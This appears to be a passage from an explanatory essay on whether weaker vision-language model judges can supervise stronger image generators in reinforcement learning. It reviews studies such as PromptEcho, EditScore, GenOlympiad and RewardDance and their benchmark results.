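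| MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | 66.9% | 74.7% | 80.4% | 13.6 | 58% |

Every student beat its teacher, but none did as well as it would have with correct labels. The wider the gap between teacher and student, the smaller the share of that gap the student recovered. Five teacher-student pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this trend is likely to matter as generators become more capable than their judges.

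Whether a student outperforms its teacher can depend on the training method. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), Li, Erfani and colleagues used a weak vision model to label training pictures for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Two common ways of adapting CLIP, training a new classifier on its image features and tuning the text prompts, produced students about as accurate as the teacher. Another method, which started from CLIP's own text representation of each category and adjusted it using the weak labels, worked better and beat strong alternatives by 3.67%.

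That fits the explanation from prior knowledge, and so does a study of language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two model families. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. In the paper's mathematical model, training is guaranteed to pull the student towards the truth only while its distance from the truth exceeds φ/μ, where φ bounds the systematic error that the teacher introduces into the training signal and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull. The student therefore improves at first, then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. More examples reduce random noise but do not change φ.

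The gains can also disappear when the teacher labels unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student performed worse than its teacher. To address this, they trained the student on several weak teachers at once and learned how much weight to give each during training. In most cases the most accurate teacher got the highest weight, although the student was trained without correct labels.

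For reward models, a gain on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on a weaker model's preferences between pairs of texts. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on new examples from the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on a different harmlessness dataset. Another recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and a student trained on correct labels, but did worse than its teacher on other data. Percentages this large arise when that gap is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. Le and colleagues get better transfer by penalising the student when its internal representations move far from their pretrained state. This method was the best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way still fell 2.61 points below its teacher on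 another dataset.

### What carries over to a generator

All these students copy labels. A generator under RL makes its own images, and the judge only has to rank the better ones above the worse ones. (Methods called "weak-to-strong diffusion" are something else again: they use the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator's predictions to steer sampling, without any judge's labels.)

The generator has one advantage over a student trained on a teacher's labels. A student that fits those labels perfectly is exactly as inaccurate as its teacher, but a generator that earns the highest possible reward from a judge with random errors makes only correct images, as the first argument showed. Because the generator never has to imitate the judge, neither the bound by Charikar and colleagues nor the limit that Yao and colleagues derive from student-teacher disagreement applies to it.

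But the generator also loses a protection that the students had. They improved on their teachers because some of the teachers' errors didn't fit what the students could represent or already knew. The judge's reward doesn't depend on what the generator knows. If misspelled signs score higher, training pushes the generator towards them, however well it could spell beforehand. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting point works against this. It resembles the one Le and colleagues use, and it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

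A student also learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas the generator produces the examples that the judge evaluates. If training makes the generator's images less like those the judge learned from, the judge is in the same position as the teachers in Jeon and colleagues' experiment.

The explanation from prior knowledge applies better to image generators. A generator's pretraining data include huge numbers of real signs, most of them spelled correctly, so a rough signal might be enough to make it use what it has learned more consistently. If so, the ceiling on its performance is roughly the best of those data, as the forum post argues. That ceiling is high for lettering but may be lower for scenes that few photographs show, such as exactly eleven cups on a table with one upside down.

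The experiments apply most directly to training judges, because a developer who trains a large VLM on a smaller judge's verdicts is training a student on a weak teacher's labels. This is reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues had their poorest results and Le and colleagues found gains that didn't transfer. The large VLM might well become a better judge than the smaller one, but the developer would need correct labels on new kinds of image to find out.

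### Whether judging is easier than drawing

To draw four cups on a table, a generator has to get the shapes, shadows and reflections right and also draw exactly four. The judge has the prompt, so it only has to check that there are four cups. If checking an image is generally easier than making one, a judge with modest abilities could supervise a generator that draws far better than the judge could.

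The argument is strongest for properties specified in the prompt. But a prompt for a portrait doesn't specify that each hand should have five fingers or that the earrings should match, so to catch such faults, the judge has to search the whole picture for anything that might be wrong. The generator can produce normal hands without this search because most hands in its training images were normal.

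Unified models, which both answer questions about images and generate images, offer a partial test. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. A question about world knowledge might show an image and ask "Who is he?" in one version and ask for a picture of him in the other. The counting questions show two kinds of object, such as three ducks and two birds, and ask the model to swap the numbers. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers in words, then in pictures.

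| Model | World knowledge | Counting | Following instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 / 68.0 | 25.0 / 10.0 | 95.7 / 90.4 | 73.0 / 56.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 / 62.6 | 19.0 / 1.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 61.3 / 30.5 |
| Bagel | 88.2 / 58.5 | 17.0 / 8.4 | 59.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 5.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 / 35.5 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 9.6 / 55.6 | 17.2 / 4.4 |

On world knowledge and reasoning, all 11 unified models did better in words than in pictures, which supports the argument. On following instructions, which here means carrying out an edit or describing its result, three of the 11 did better in pictures. OmniGen2 could make many edits whose results it failed to describe. This should worry someone who uses such a model as a judge, and developers already rely on VLM judges for editing.

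Counting was hard in both forms. Even GPT-5-mini, which gives only text answers and did best among the models tested, got 30.3% of the counting questions right, so a judge can be better at a skill than the generator and still be poor at it. GPT-5-mini also graded the pictures and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200 answers, but it had reference answers to compare the pictures with.

GapEval doesn't test judging, which could be easier than its text scores suggest. A judge is given the prompt and a finished picture and has to say whether they match, whereas a model answering in words has to find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on new facts in one form, text or images, and found that this often had little effect on the other. So even when one network does both jobs, getting better at drawing something doesn't reliably make it better at recognising it.

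Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, provide evidence against the assumption that reading a picture is easier than drawing one. They gave models mazes, sliding-block puzzles and other visual planning tasks, along with pictures meant to help, some generated by the models and others known to be correct. Most open unified models solved almost nothing even with the correct pictures, so bad drawing could not have been the main cause of their failures. Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM that doesn't generate images, solved 55% of easy mazes when a correct grid with coordinates was overlaid on the picture, compared with 5% when it reasoned in text without the grid. It solved none of the medium or hard mazes either way. Planning a route is more demanding than checking a picture against a prompt, but both depend on reading positions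 and relations correctly, and crowded scenes contain many of them.

### A judge that solved fewer problems than its student

One example of a model overtaking its supervisor comes from mathematics. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had already learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek. On the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, GPT-4o solved 42% of the problems and the Qwen model solved 50%.

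The researchers generated 9,000 synthetic integrals as variants of exam questions for the Qwen model to practise on. GPT-4o judged each final answer correct or incorrect, seeing only the problem and the answer, without the working or a reference solution. After reinforcement learning on these verdicts, the Qwen model averaged 67% on the exam. It was still improving when the cost of GPT-4o's verdicts led the researchers to stop.

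When the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B judged itself instead, it rose by 8 points to 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues think the fixed judge probably limited its improvement. But a different run in the same paper passed its judge's own score by 25 points.

The 67% result shows that a judge need not be able to solve a problem to teach another model to solve it, but it doesn't show that a poor judge can do so. GPT-4o's 42% measures how well it finds integrals. Checking an integral is much easier, because differentiating the answer should give back the original function. Simonds and colleagues report that GPT-4o's verdicts stayed in line with mathematical correctness. Its t was therefore probably well above its f throughout, so it may not have been a weak judge in the sense that matters for training.

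The size of the gain is also uncertain. The exam has only 20 problems, and the 17-point gain is measured against the untrained model. Random rewards have raised mathematics scores in other work, so a run with random verdicts would be needed to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-4o's judgment. Training also ended before it was clear whether the model would level off or start to exploit its judge.

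The integration result depended on the judge receiving the whole answer as a short line of text, to which it could apply a fixed procedure. A VLM judge has to perceive the image first, and if it perceives a misshapen letter as a normal one, no later calculation will reveal the fault. Small judges have improved image generators too, but we can't infer from the integration result why they did, or whether they would continue to once the remaining faults were too small for them to see.

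## The view that the limit lies in how the judge is asked and trained

How people question a VLM can affect whether it detects a small fault. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with human rankings of edits far more often when it saw both images at once than when it scored them one at a time. In the Countdown experiments by Simonds and colleagues, the wording of the instructions determined whether the same judge stayed reliable. On a third view, such cases are typical, because a VLM often extracts more information from an image than its verdict reflects. If a judge does badly when asked for a score, developers may get better results by extracting its knowledge in another way, splitting the task into simpler questions, or training it for the task.

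In the filtering model, t and f describe a VLM together with the question it is asked. A misspelling may be invisible to a VLM when it is asked to rate the picture from 0 to 10, but easy to catch when it is asked to copy out the letters on the sign. People who take this view can accept that training never removes an invisible error, but they deny that the choice of VLM alone determines which errors are invisible.

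This view can't be right in every case. A VLM first converts an image into a list of numbers, and if a normal letter and a malformed one produce the same numbers, no question about that image will help the VLM tell them apart. An enlarged crop of the letter might, because it gives the VLM a new image to convert. The most informative experiments therefore keep the VLM the same and change only what it is asked to do with the image.

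### Reading a probability instead of asking for a score

Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment with their method, PromptEcho. The VLM receives the generated image x and a fixed request q, "Describe this image in detail." It doesn't write a description. Instead, the method measures how probable the original prompt c would be as the VLM's answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

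R(x, c) = (1/|c|) · Σ log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_{t−1}, x, q)

The sum runs over the |c| tokens of the prompt, and p is the probability the VLM assigns to each token given the image, the request and the tokens before it. The reward is therefore the mean log-probability of the prompt's tokens.

Suppose the prompt is "four red cups" and each word is one token. For a picture of four red cups, the VLM might give the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, which makes the reward −0.34. If the picture has only three cups, the probability of "four" might fall to 0.1 and the reward to −0.88. The word "cups" may be easy to guess after "four red", but that raises the reward of every picture for this prompt by about the same amount, so the group advantage removes it.

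Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B write captions of 200 to 400 words for about 100,000 images, then used the captions as training prompts. The generator, Z-Image, made eight images per caption, and the same VLM, with its weights frozen, supplied the rewards. A second run used the same generator and VLM, but had the VLM write down a score for each image. A third run used PromptEcho with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

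| Reward used to train Z-Image | Net win rate | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIFBench, short prompts | TIIFBench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 | 86.90 | 84.91 | 83.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompt probability | +26.8 points | 0.82 | 87.92 | 88.50 | 88.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, written score | −3.3 points | 0.76 | 86.86 | 82.40 | 84.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompt probability | +18.3 points | 0.77 | 87.15 | 89.08 | 87.69 |

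The net win rate is the share of comparisons the trained generator won against the original, minus the share it lost. Another VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the winners on 2,000 captions from the same source as the training captions but not used in training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the written score's failure to ties. If a VLM gives its usual score to nine images in ten, all eight images for a prompt get that score 43% of the time, and the group is wasted. In most of the other groups, one or two unusual scores determine the update, and those scores may be due to chance. Probabilities are almost never equal, so they preserve small differences that a whole-number score rounds away.

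The comparisons fit this explanation. When Gemini compared the score-trained generator with the original, it found no winner in 40.8% of cases, against 3.8% for PromptEcho, so training on scores had apparently changed the pictures little. However, the generator's score in DPG-Bench's "global" category fell from 91.6 to 78.7, possibly because unusual training scores pushed it in arbitrary directions.

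PromptEcho improved results on GenEval, which uses quite different prompts and object detectors for grading. It raised the counting score from 0.75 to 0.85 and the score for giving each object the right attributes from 0.59 to 0.73. With written scores, the same two figures reached 0.79 and 0.59. The GenEval results address most of the concern that PromptEcho rewards images for matching a certain style of caption and that the net win rate tests the same thing. PromptEcho also worked on a second generator, QwenImage-2512, with a net win rate of +16.2 points.

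The size comparison supports this view. Switching from a written score to a probability added 30.1 points to the net win rate, while going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 8.5. The small VLM with PromptEcho beat the large one with written scores on every measure in the table. It did so even though its training captions came from the large VLM, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend using one VLM for both captions and rewards. A developer who had tested only written scores might have concluded that 32 billion parameters were too few.

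However, the experiment doesn't rule out written scores. Each result comes from a single training run, and Liu and colleagues tried only one way of asking for a score. Averaging several scores for each image would also break ties, as would weighting every possible score by the probability the VLM assigns it.

PromptEcho is particularly weak on small faults when the caption is long, because its reward is a mean over the whole prompt. If a wrong letter lowers the probability of one token from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward falls by 0.11 for a 20-token label but by only 0.007 for a 300-token caption, a drop that ordinary variation in the other tokens could easily hide.

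Liu and colleagues reduced this dilution in an experiment with advertising posters. They changed the request so that the VLM had to list the marketing text in the poster, and used the probability of the correct list as the reward. The share of posters with every character right rose from 68% to 75% on 5,000 test cases. The grader was Qwen3.5-Plus, from the same family as the VLM that supplied the rewards, so neither percentage would reflect faults that Qwen models tend to overlook. The experiment also lacked a parallel run with written scores, so we can't tell how much the change of method contributed.

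Even with a shorter label, a VLM can predict a word from the words before it without reading it off the image. If the prompt calls for a sign with the word OPEN and the picture shows OPEM, the VLM may still assign a high probability to "OPEN". Liu and colleagues list subtle text errors and fine photographic aesthetics among the areas where PromptEcho may not give an effective reward. They add that the method doesn't use a VLM's ability to reason step by step, which could matter for complicated prompts.

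### Training a judge for the task

Luo and colleagues kept the written score and trained the judge instead. For each editing instruction, five randomly chosen editing models each produced an attempt, and GPT-4.1 wrote a score and reasons for every attempt. The researchers discarded instructions that none of the five models could carry out and those on which all five scored about the same. They then trained general VLMs from the Qwen2.5-VL family to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasons and scores. The resulting judges, called EditScore, have 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

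They then trained the image editor OmniGen2 by RL with different judges. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs in their own EditReward-Bench on which the judge gave a higher overall score to the edit people preferred. The other two columns show the trained editor's benchmark scores, which are on different scales.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with people | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
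|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, mean of four verdicts | 72.7% | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore built on Qwen3-VL-8B, mean of four verdicts | – | 6.89 | 3.62 |

Luo and colleagues report that training with Qwen2.5-VL-72B was unstable and that the model "fails to provide meaningful guidance". Yet in their table, the editor trained with it improved on both benchmarks, and on ImgEdit-Bench it came within 0.03 of the editor trained with EditScore-7B. EditScore-7B has a clearer advantage on GEdit-Bench, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.45. That interval accounts for chance in the selection of test cases but not in training, since there was one run per judge. After special training, a judge with a tenth of the parameters was therefore at least as effective for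 training the editor, and probably more effective.

The 7-billion-parameter EditScore also shows the effect of averaging most clearly. One verdict agrees with people on 65.9% of pairs, the mean of two on 71.4% and the mean of four on 72.7%. For the largest EditScore, the figures are 70.3%, 75.7% and 76.3%. The small judge is faster with four verdicts per image than the middle-sized judge is with one. On the same four graphics processors, it scores 16.2 images a second, compared with 9.5 for the middle-sized judge, which also agrees with people less often, at 68.0%.

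Part of this gain probably comes from breaking ties, which EditReward-Bench counts as errors. Averages of whole numbers tie less often than the numbers themselves. The differences between marks support this explanation. Averaging four verdicts raised the small judge's agreement by 13 points on instruction-following, which is a single whole-number mark, but by only 7 on overall quality, which combines several marks and should tie less often even before averaging. Fewer ties should help in training too, and Luo and colleagues found that the averaged reward made RL converge faster and end at a higher level.

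The form of the score also affected how often the small judge agreed with people. It agreed on 60.5% of pairs when trained to score from 0 to 10, 65.9% on a scale from 0 to 25, and 62.9% on a scale from 0 to 30, so a finer scale helps only up to a point. Writing the reasons before the score added another 3.8 points compared with giving the score alone.

Among "advanced" edits, the judge was weakest on portrait retouching, where agreement rose from 28.4% with one verdict to 56.9% with four, and on requests that combined several edits, where it rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. Agreement on text changes was much higher, at 73.6% with one verdict and 85.8% with four, so poor reading doesn't seem to explain the low agreement on advanced edits overall. Luo and colleagues take the improvement on retouching as a sign that the judge has "latent knowledge" that one verdict doesn't bring out. But 56.9% is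 not far above chance, and a judge that gave nearly every retouched portrait the same score would also start well below 50% and rise once averaging broke the ties.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the spread of a judge's scores can matter more than the accuracy of the model that labelled its training data. They trained two small judges on the same edits, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. GPT-5 agrees with people more often than GPT-4.1 does, yet the two trained judges were about equally accurate, at 63.7% and 63.8%. The judge trained on GPT-4.1's labels had more widely spread scores, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53, and produced the better editor. That editor scored 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 graded the results, and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did.

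These gaps are less than a tenth of a point and come from one run each, so they are weak evidence. Spread also may not matter in itself, because the paper's training formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so doubling every score would leave the advantages unchanged. A wider spread helps only if it increases the difference between good and bad edits relative to the random variation between verdicts, or if it produces fewer ties.

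The RL algorithm also limited the editor's performance. With EditScore-7B still supplying the rewards, a newer algorithm raised the GEdit-Bench score from 6.68 to 7.21, about twice the gain from replacing Qwen2.5-VL-72B with EditScore-7B. The editor could therefore still improve under the same judge after reaching 6.68, though a developer who saw the score level off there could easily have blamed the judge.

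### Dividing the task and marking the evidence

Some of EditScore's mistakes come from giving one mark for several things. One instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a black-and-white cat brown. The editor removed the radiator but left the cat with harsh orange patches, and the judge gave 22 out of 25 for carrying out the instruction. Separate questions about the radiator and the cat would stop success on one part from making up for failure on the other. They might not be enough here, because the judge's explanation described the cat as now brown, so it might also have answered the question about the cat wrongly. A more reliable method would have to tie each answer to something visible in the image.

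*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents a method of this kind. It is a benchmark of 801 deliberately difficult prompts, each with its own evaluation program, and is unrelated to Multimodal RewardBench 2. One prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Since 23 sixes make 138, at least 16 of the dice must show a six.

Evaluation begins with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice in the picture and whether their top faces are clearly visible. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers yes or no, and a single "no" means a score of zero. If the picture passes, the program draws a box around each die and has the judge check whether the boxes are in the right places. If they aren't, the program tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The judge then reads the number on each die, and the program saves it in a file with the box's position and size. Finally, a fixed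 script counts the dice in the file and adds up their numbers, then compares the count with 23 and the total with 131.

The VLM never has to count to 23 or add anything, which VLMs often get wrong. It also has little opportunity to default to the expected answer, because the rules for writing these programs forbid giving the expected count to the step that proposes the boxes and limit each question to one visible fact. Other tasks use other marks. To check whether a compass needle points to the setting sun, for example, the program extends the needle with a line and tests whether that line crosses the sun's outline.

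Hu and colleagues compared this procedure's answers with the majority answer of three people on 365 questions about images from five generators. The two matched on 95.3% of the questions, including 95.7% of the 234 hard ones. The procedure passed 174 of the 187 cases that people passed and 4 of the 178 that they failed, so t = 93.0% and f = 2.2%. If whole images had the same rates, one round of filtering would raise the share of correct images from 60% to about 98%.

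The comparison with direct questioning used 117 hard questions whose answers depend on such marks. When Hu and colleagues put these questions to the VLM directly, it agreed with people on 68.4% of them. With boxes and lines, the same VLM agreed with people on 91.5%, and the number of disagreements fell from 37 to 10. Once the questions were simple enough, a stronger VLM added little. When GPT-4.1 or the much newer GPT-5.6 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, each pair of judges gave the same result on more than 96% of the 365 questions.

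The human comparison scored people's answers with the same scripts as the VLM's, so it tests the VLM's perception against people's but doesn't test the scripts. If a script checked the wrong property, the human and automatic results would agree and both would be wrong. Hu and colleagues rely on spot checks and further AI checks to catch such mistakes.

The agreement figures also cover only the questions that the procedure could grade. When the boxes or lines still don't fit after the last attempt, often because objects are tiny, overlapping or close to the background in colour, GenOlympiad withholds the task instead of guessing. It withholds a larger share for weaker generators, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between the share withheld and the strict score across 25 systems. This probably raises the weaker generators' average scores, since some of their most muddled pictures are left out.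 But the pattern also runs against the worry that a fixed judge becomes less able to grade pictures as generators improve, because on these prompts the better generators made pictures that were easier to check.

The strict score is the percentage of graded tasks on which a picture passes every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
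| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

The scores are low because Hu and colleagues selected prompts on which generators fail. The five generators they used for the selection included GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, which may have lowered those two models' scores relative to the others. On prompts like the dice one, which require the generator to work out something they don't state, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 6.5 to 55.8. Much of the difficulty evidently came from the calculation rather than the drawing.

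GenOlympiad therefore shows that an inexpensive VLM can reliably grade tasks on which the best generators usually fail. The dispute is about a slightly different situation, in which the judge is weaker than the generator, meaning that it misses faults the generator has largely learned to avoid. Generators still make the faults in GenOlympiad all the time, and most of these are large enough to see once someone knows where to look. The benchmark provides less evidence about faults too small to locate, because those are among the cases it withholds.

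### Borrowed strength

The main objection to this third view is that the weaker judges in these examples had help from stronger models. EditScore learned from GPT-4.1's scores, and Claude Opus 5 wrote GenOlympiad's evaluation programs. If a weak judge works only with a strong model's help, the strong model is arguably the real supervisor. The method would then fail in the case that matters most, when the generator is more capable than every available judge, because no stronger judge would be available to help.

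The objection is strong against EditScore. With one verdict per edit, the largest version agrees with people 70.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for its teacher, GPT-4.1, and the smaller versions do worse. EditScore overtakes its teacher only when several of its verdicts are averaged, and Luo and colleagues did not do the same for GPT-4.1. As a reward for RL, the 7-billion-parameter version was also about as good as GPT-4.1. The version built on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B did better than GPT-4.1 on GEdit-Bench, by 6.89 to 6.73, but slightly worse on ImgEdit-Bench, and its verdicts were also averaged. The results suggest that special training mostly transfers the teacher's skill to a model cheap enough to run on every image, rather than creating a judge that can detect faults its teacher can't. That transfer has great practical value, since Luo and colleagues consider large commercial VLMs too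 expensive for RL.

Developers could use human labels in place of GPT-4.1's. The judge would still be learning from a stronger source, but that source would be people, who can spot a misspelled sign however good the generator becomes. This works as long as people can see the faults and developers can afford enough labels.

GenOlympiad instead borrows a plan for checking the generated pictures. Claude Opus 5 wrote the plan without looking at the pictures, using 43 basic operations and examples supplied by the researchers. A competent programmer could have written the script that adds up the dice, and the script doesn't become less accurate when the generator gets better at drawing dice. Writing such a plan doesn't require better vision than the judge has, but someone must know in advance what might be wrong. That is easy when the prompt specifies 23 dice and much harder when the fault is an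 extra finger that no prompt mentions.

PromptEcho is the least affected by the objection. The run with probabilities and the run with written scores used the same frozen VLM and the same captions, so no outside model can explain the 30-point difference between them. Averaging and showing a judge two images together instead of one at a time don't rely on an outside model either. These results support a modest version of the view, which is that developers often get much less information out of a VLM than it has taken in, so failing with one kind of question is poor evidence that the VLM can't detect a fault.

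They don't support the stronger claim that any judge can work if the question is good enough. Luo and colleagues trace some of EditScore's failures to the underlying VLM, which struggles with fine detail at high resolution. When the skin in a man's portrait had been lightly smoothed, the judge reported no visible difference and gave the edit zero. Enlarging part of the image may help with such cases, but at some point a developer needs a VLM with better vision. A fair test would ask one VLM several kinds of question about a known fault. If all of them failed while a stronger VLM caught the fault with a plain question, the limit would lie in the judge.

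### From grading to training

GenOlympiad is a benchmark, and Hu and colleagues did not train a generator on its grades. One obstacle to doing so is the amount of computation. Grading each image takes 59.5 calls to the VLM on average, so the 288 images that Luo and colleagues scored per training step would take about 17,000 calls, compared with about 2,300 for EditScore with four verdicts. That might be feasible. Writing the programs is probably the greater obstacle, because Luo and colleagues prepared 60,000 training examples for RL and GenOlympiad has programs for 801 prompts.

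Ties would also return. FLUX.2 dev passes 3.5% of its graded tasks under strict scoring, so at least 65% of 12-image groups would contain no success and would be wasted. Partial credit would help, but not for pictures that fail an easy question, because those get zero under both kinds of scoring.

A developer would also have to decide what to do with images the procedure can't grade. Leaving them out means the generator gets no correction for its most confused pictures. Scoring them zero would teach it to draw objects that are large, separate and easy to box, even when the prompt calls for a heap of overlapping coins.

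## Whether stronger judges produce better generators

If a judge's weaknesses hold a generator back, replacing the judge with a better one and changing nothing else should improve the generator. Several groups have tried this, mostly with judges of increasing size. A better judge should help under all three views, so a positive result doesn't settle the dispute. These experiments are more useful for testing whether the weakest judges help at all, whether capable generators benefit less from them, and whether the judge's size is what makes the difference.

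### Judges from 1 to 26 billion parameters

The most detailed comparison is in *RewardDance*, which trained five judges from one family of VLMs, InternVL, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each judge receives two images for the same prompt, along with instructions on what to check, such as whether the right objects are present. It answers whether one image is better than the other, and the reward is the probability of "yes":

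r = P("yes" | new image, reference image, prompt, instructions)

The reference images come from the generator. Before training, it makes up to 16 images for each prompt, and the judge ranks them by comparing them in pairs. So a new image gets a high reward only if the judge prefers it to one of the better images the generator could already make.

The training method, ReFL, calculates how small changes to an image would change the judge's probability of "yes", which is possible because the judge is a neural network. It then uses the result to adjust the generator so that its images raise that probability. Flow-GRPO instead compares images within a group.

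Human raters then checked whether the trained generators' images showed the key elements of 240 prompts, and gave a score out of 100. The table shows these scores for two generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0. It also shows how often each judge agreed with people on about 2,500 held-out pairs from its own training source ("familiar") and on more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets ("new"). The last column involves no training. Seedream starts from several noise patterns, and a version of the judge that scores images individually is used repeatedly to discard the least promising attempts.

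| Judge | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, new pairs | FLUX.1-dev after RL | Seedream 3.0 after RL | Seedream 3.0 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

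Every judge improved both generators, including the smallest, a 1B judge that disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs. But the 1B judge helped FLUX.1-dev much more than Seedream. FLUX.1-dev gained 3.7 of its eventual 6.6 points with this judge, while Seedream gained only 0.8 of its 10.7.

Larger judges also gave better results in video. In *RewardDance*, people compared videos from Seedance 1.0 before and after training, and the score was the share of comparisons the trained version won minus the share it lost. For videos made from text, the score rose from +28% with the 1B judge to +49% with the 26B judge. For videos made from a starting image, it rose from +29% to +47%. Each increase in judge size raised the score in both cases, though the smallest judge's score was more than half the largest's.

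Human grading makes these results more convincing than scores from another VLM would be, but small differences in the table still mean little. If raters simply passed or failed each of the 240 images, a score of 80 would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Giving partial credit and using the same prompts for every judge should reduce the error, but not by enough to make the 0.2-point difference between the 2B and 4B judges on FLUX.1-dev meaningful. Seedream's ten-point gain from the smallest judge to the largest is much harder to attribute to chance.

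Other changes to the judge had effects comparable to those of increasing its size. Training the 8B judge on written explanations from a stronger VLM, SEED-VL 1.5, raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, more than half the way to the 84.8 it reached with the 26B judge. Seedream also scored 83.6 when the judge compared new images with the best two of 16 earlier ones, but 80.6 when it compared them with the worst two. For FLUX.1-dev, replacing an 8B judge that scores each image with one that compares two images added 2.2 points, while going from 8B to 26B added only 0.6.

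### Whether larger generators need larger judges

*RewardDance* also trained Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the full model's parameters. Going from the 8B to the 26B judge raised the full model's score by 3.2 points, from 81.6 to 84.8, and the Lite model's by 1.8, from 65.5 to 67.3. The paper concludes that larger generators "require commensurately larger reward models" to reach their full potential.

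The difference also appears when the gains are measured in odds instead of points. If the scores are read as shares of correct images, the larger judge multiplied the odds of a correct image by 1.26 for the full model and by 1.08 for the Lite model. In the filtering model, replacing a worse judge with a better one for one round raises the odds by the same factor for every generator, if the generators make the same kinds of fault. So either the two generators made different kinds of fault, or they differed in how well they learned from the same judge.

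The paper's conclusion holds only if the gains differ because the two generators make different mistakes. The full model would already avoid most coarse mistakes, and only the 26B judge would notice many of those that remain. But a larger network may learn more from any useful reward, and so would also gain more from a better judge. A 1.4-point difference between the gains, from only two generators and two judges, isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but measuring t and f for both judges on images from both generators could do so.

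The contrast between FLUX.1-dev and the full Seedream model is more suggestive. FLUX.1-dev started with the lower score and got most of its improvement from the 1B judge, whereas Seedream started higher and got almost nothing from it. We would expect this if Seedream had already learned to avoid most of the faults the 1B judge could detect. However, the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than skill, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either.

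A better generator does not always need a stronger judge. The full Seedream model scored 74.9 with the 1B judge, while the Lite model scored 67.3 with the 26B judge. Generators trained with the same judge also scored very differently. With the 26B judge, the Lite model reached 67.3, FLUX.1-dev 73.6 and the full Seedream model 84.8, though these differences are consistent even with the view that a better generator needs a stronger judge.

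### Accuracy and the spread of rewards

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark poorly predicts how well a generator does after training with it. The 4B judge was less accurate than the 2B judge on familiar pairs (65.4% against 69.4%), yet Seedream scored 4.2 points higher when trained with it. *RewardDance* argues that accuracy on new pairs is the better guide. This measure ranks the five judges in the same order as Seedream's results, except that it ties the 4B and 8B judges, and Seedream scored 2.1 points higher with the 8B. But accuracy on familiar pairs ranks the judges in the same order as FLUX.1-dev's results, where the 2B judge did slightly better than the 4B. Five judges are too few to show that either kind of accuracy predicts training results.

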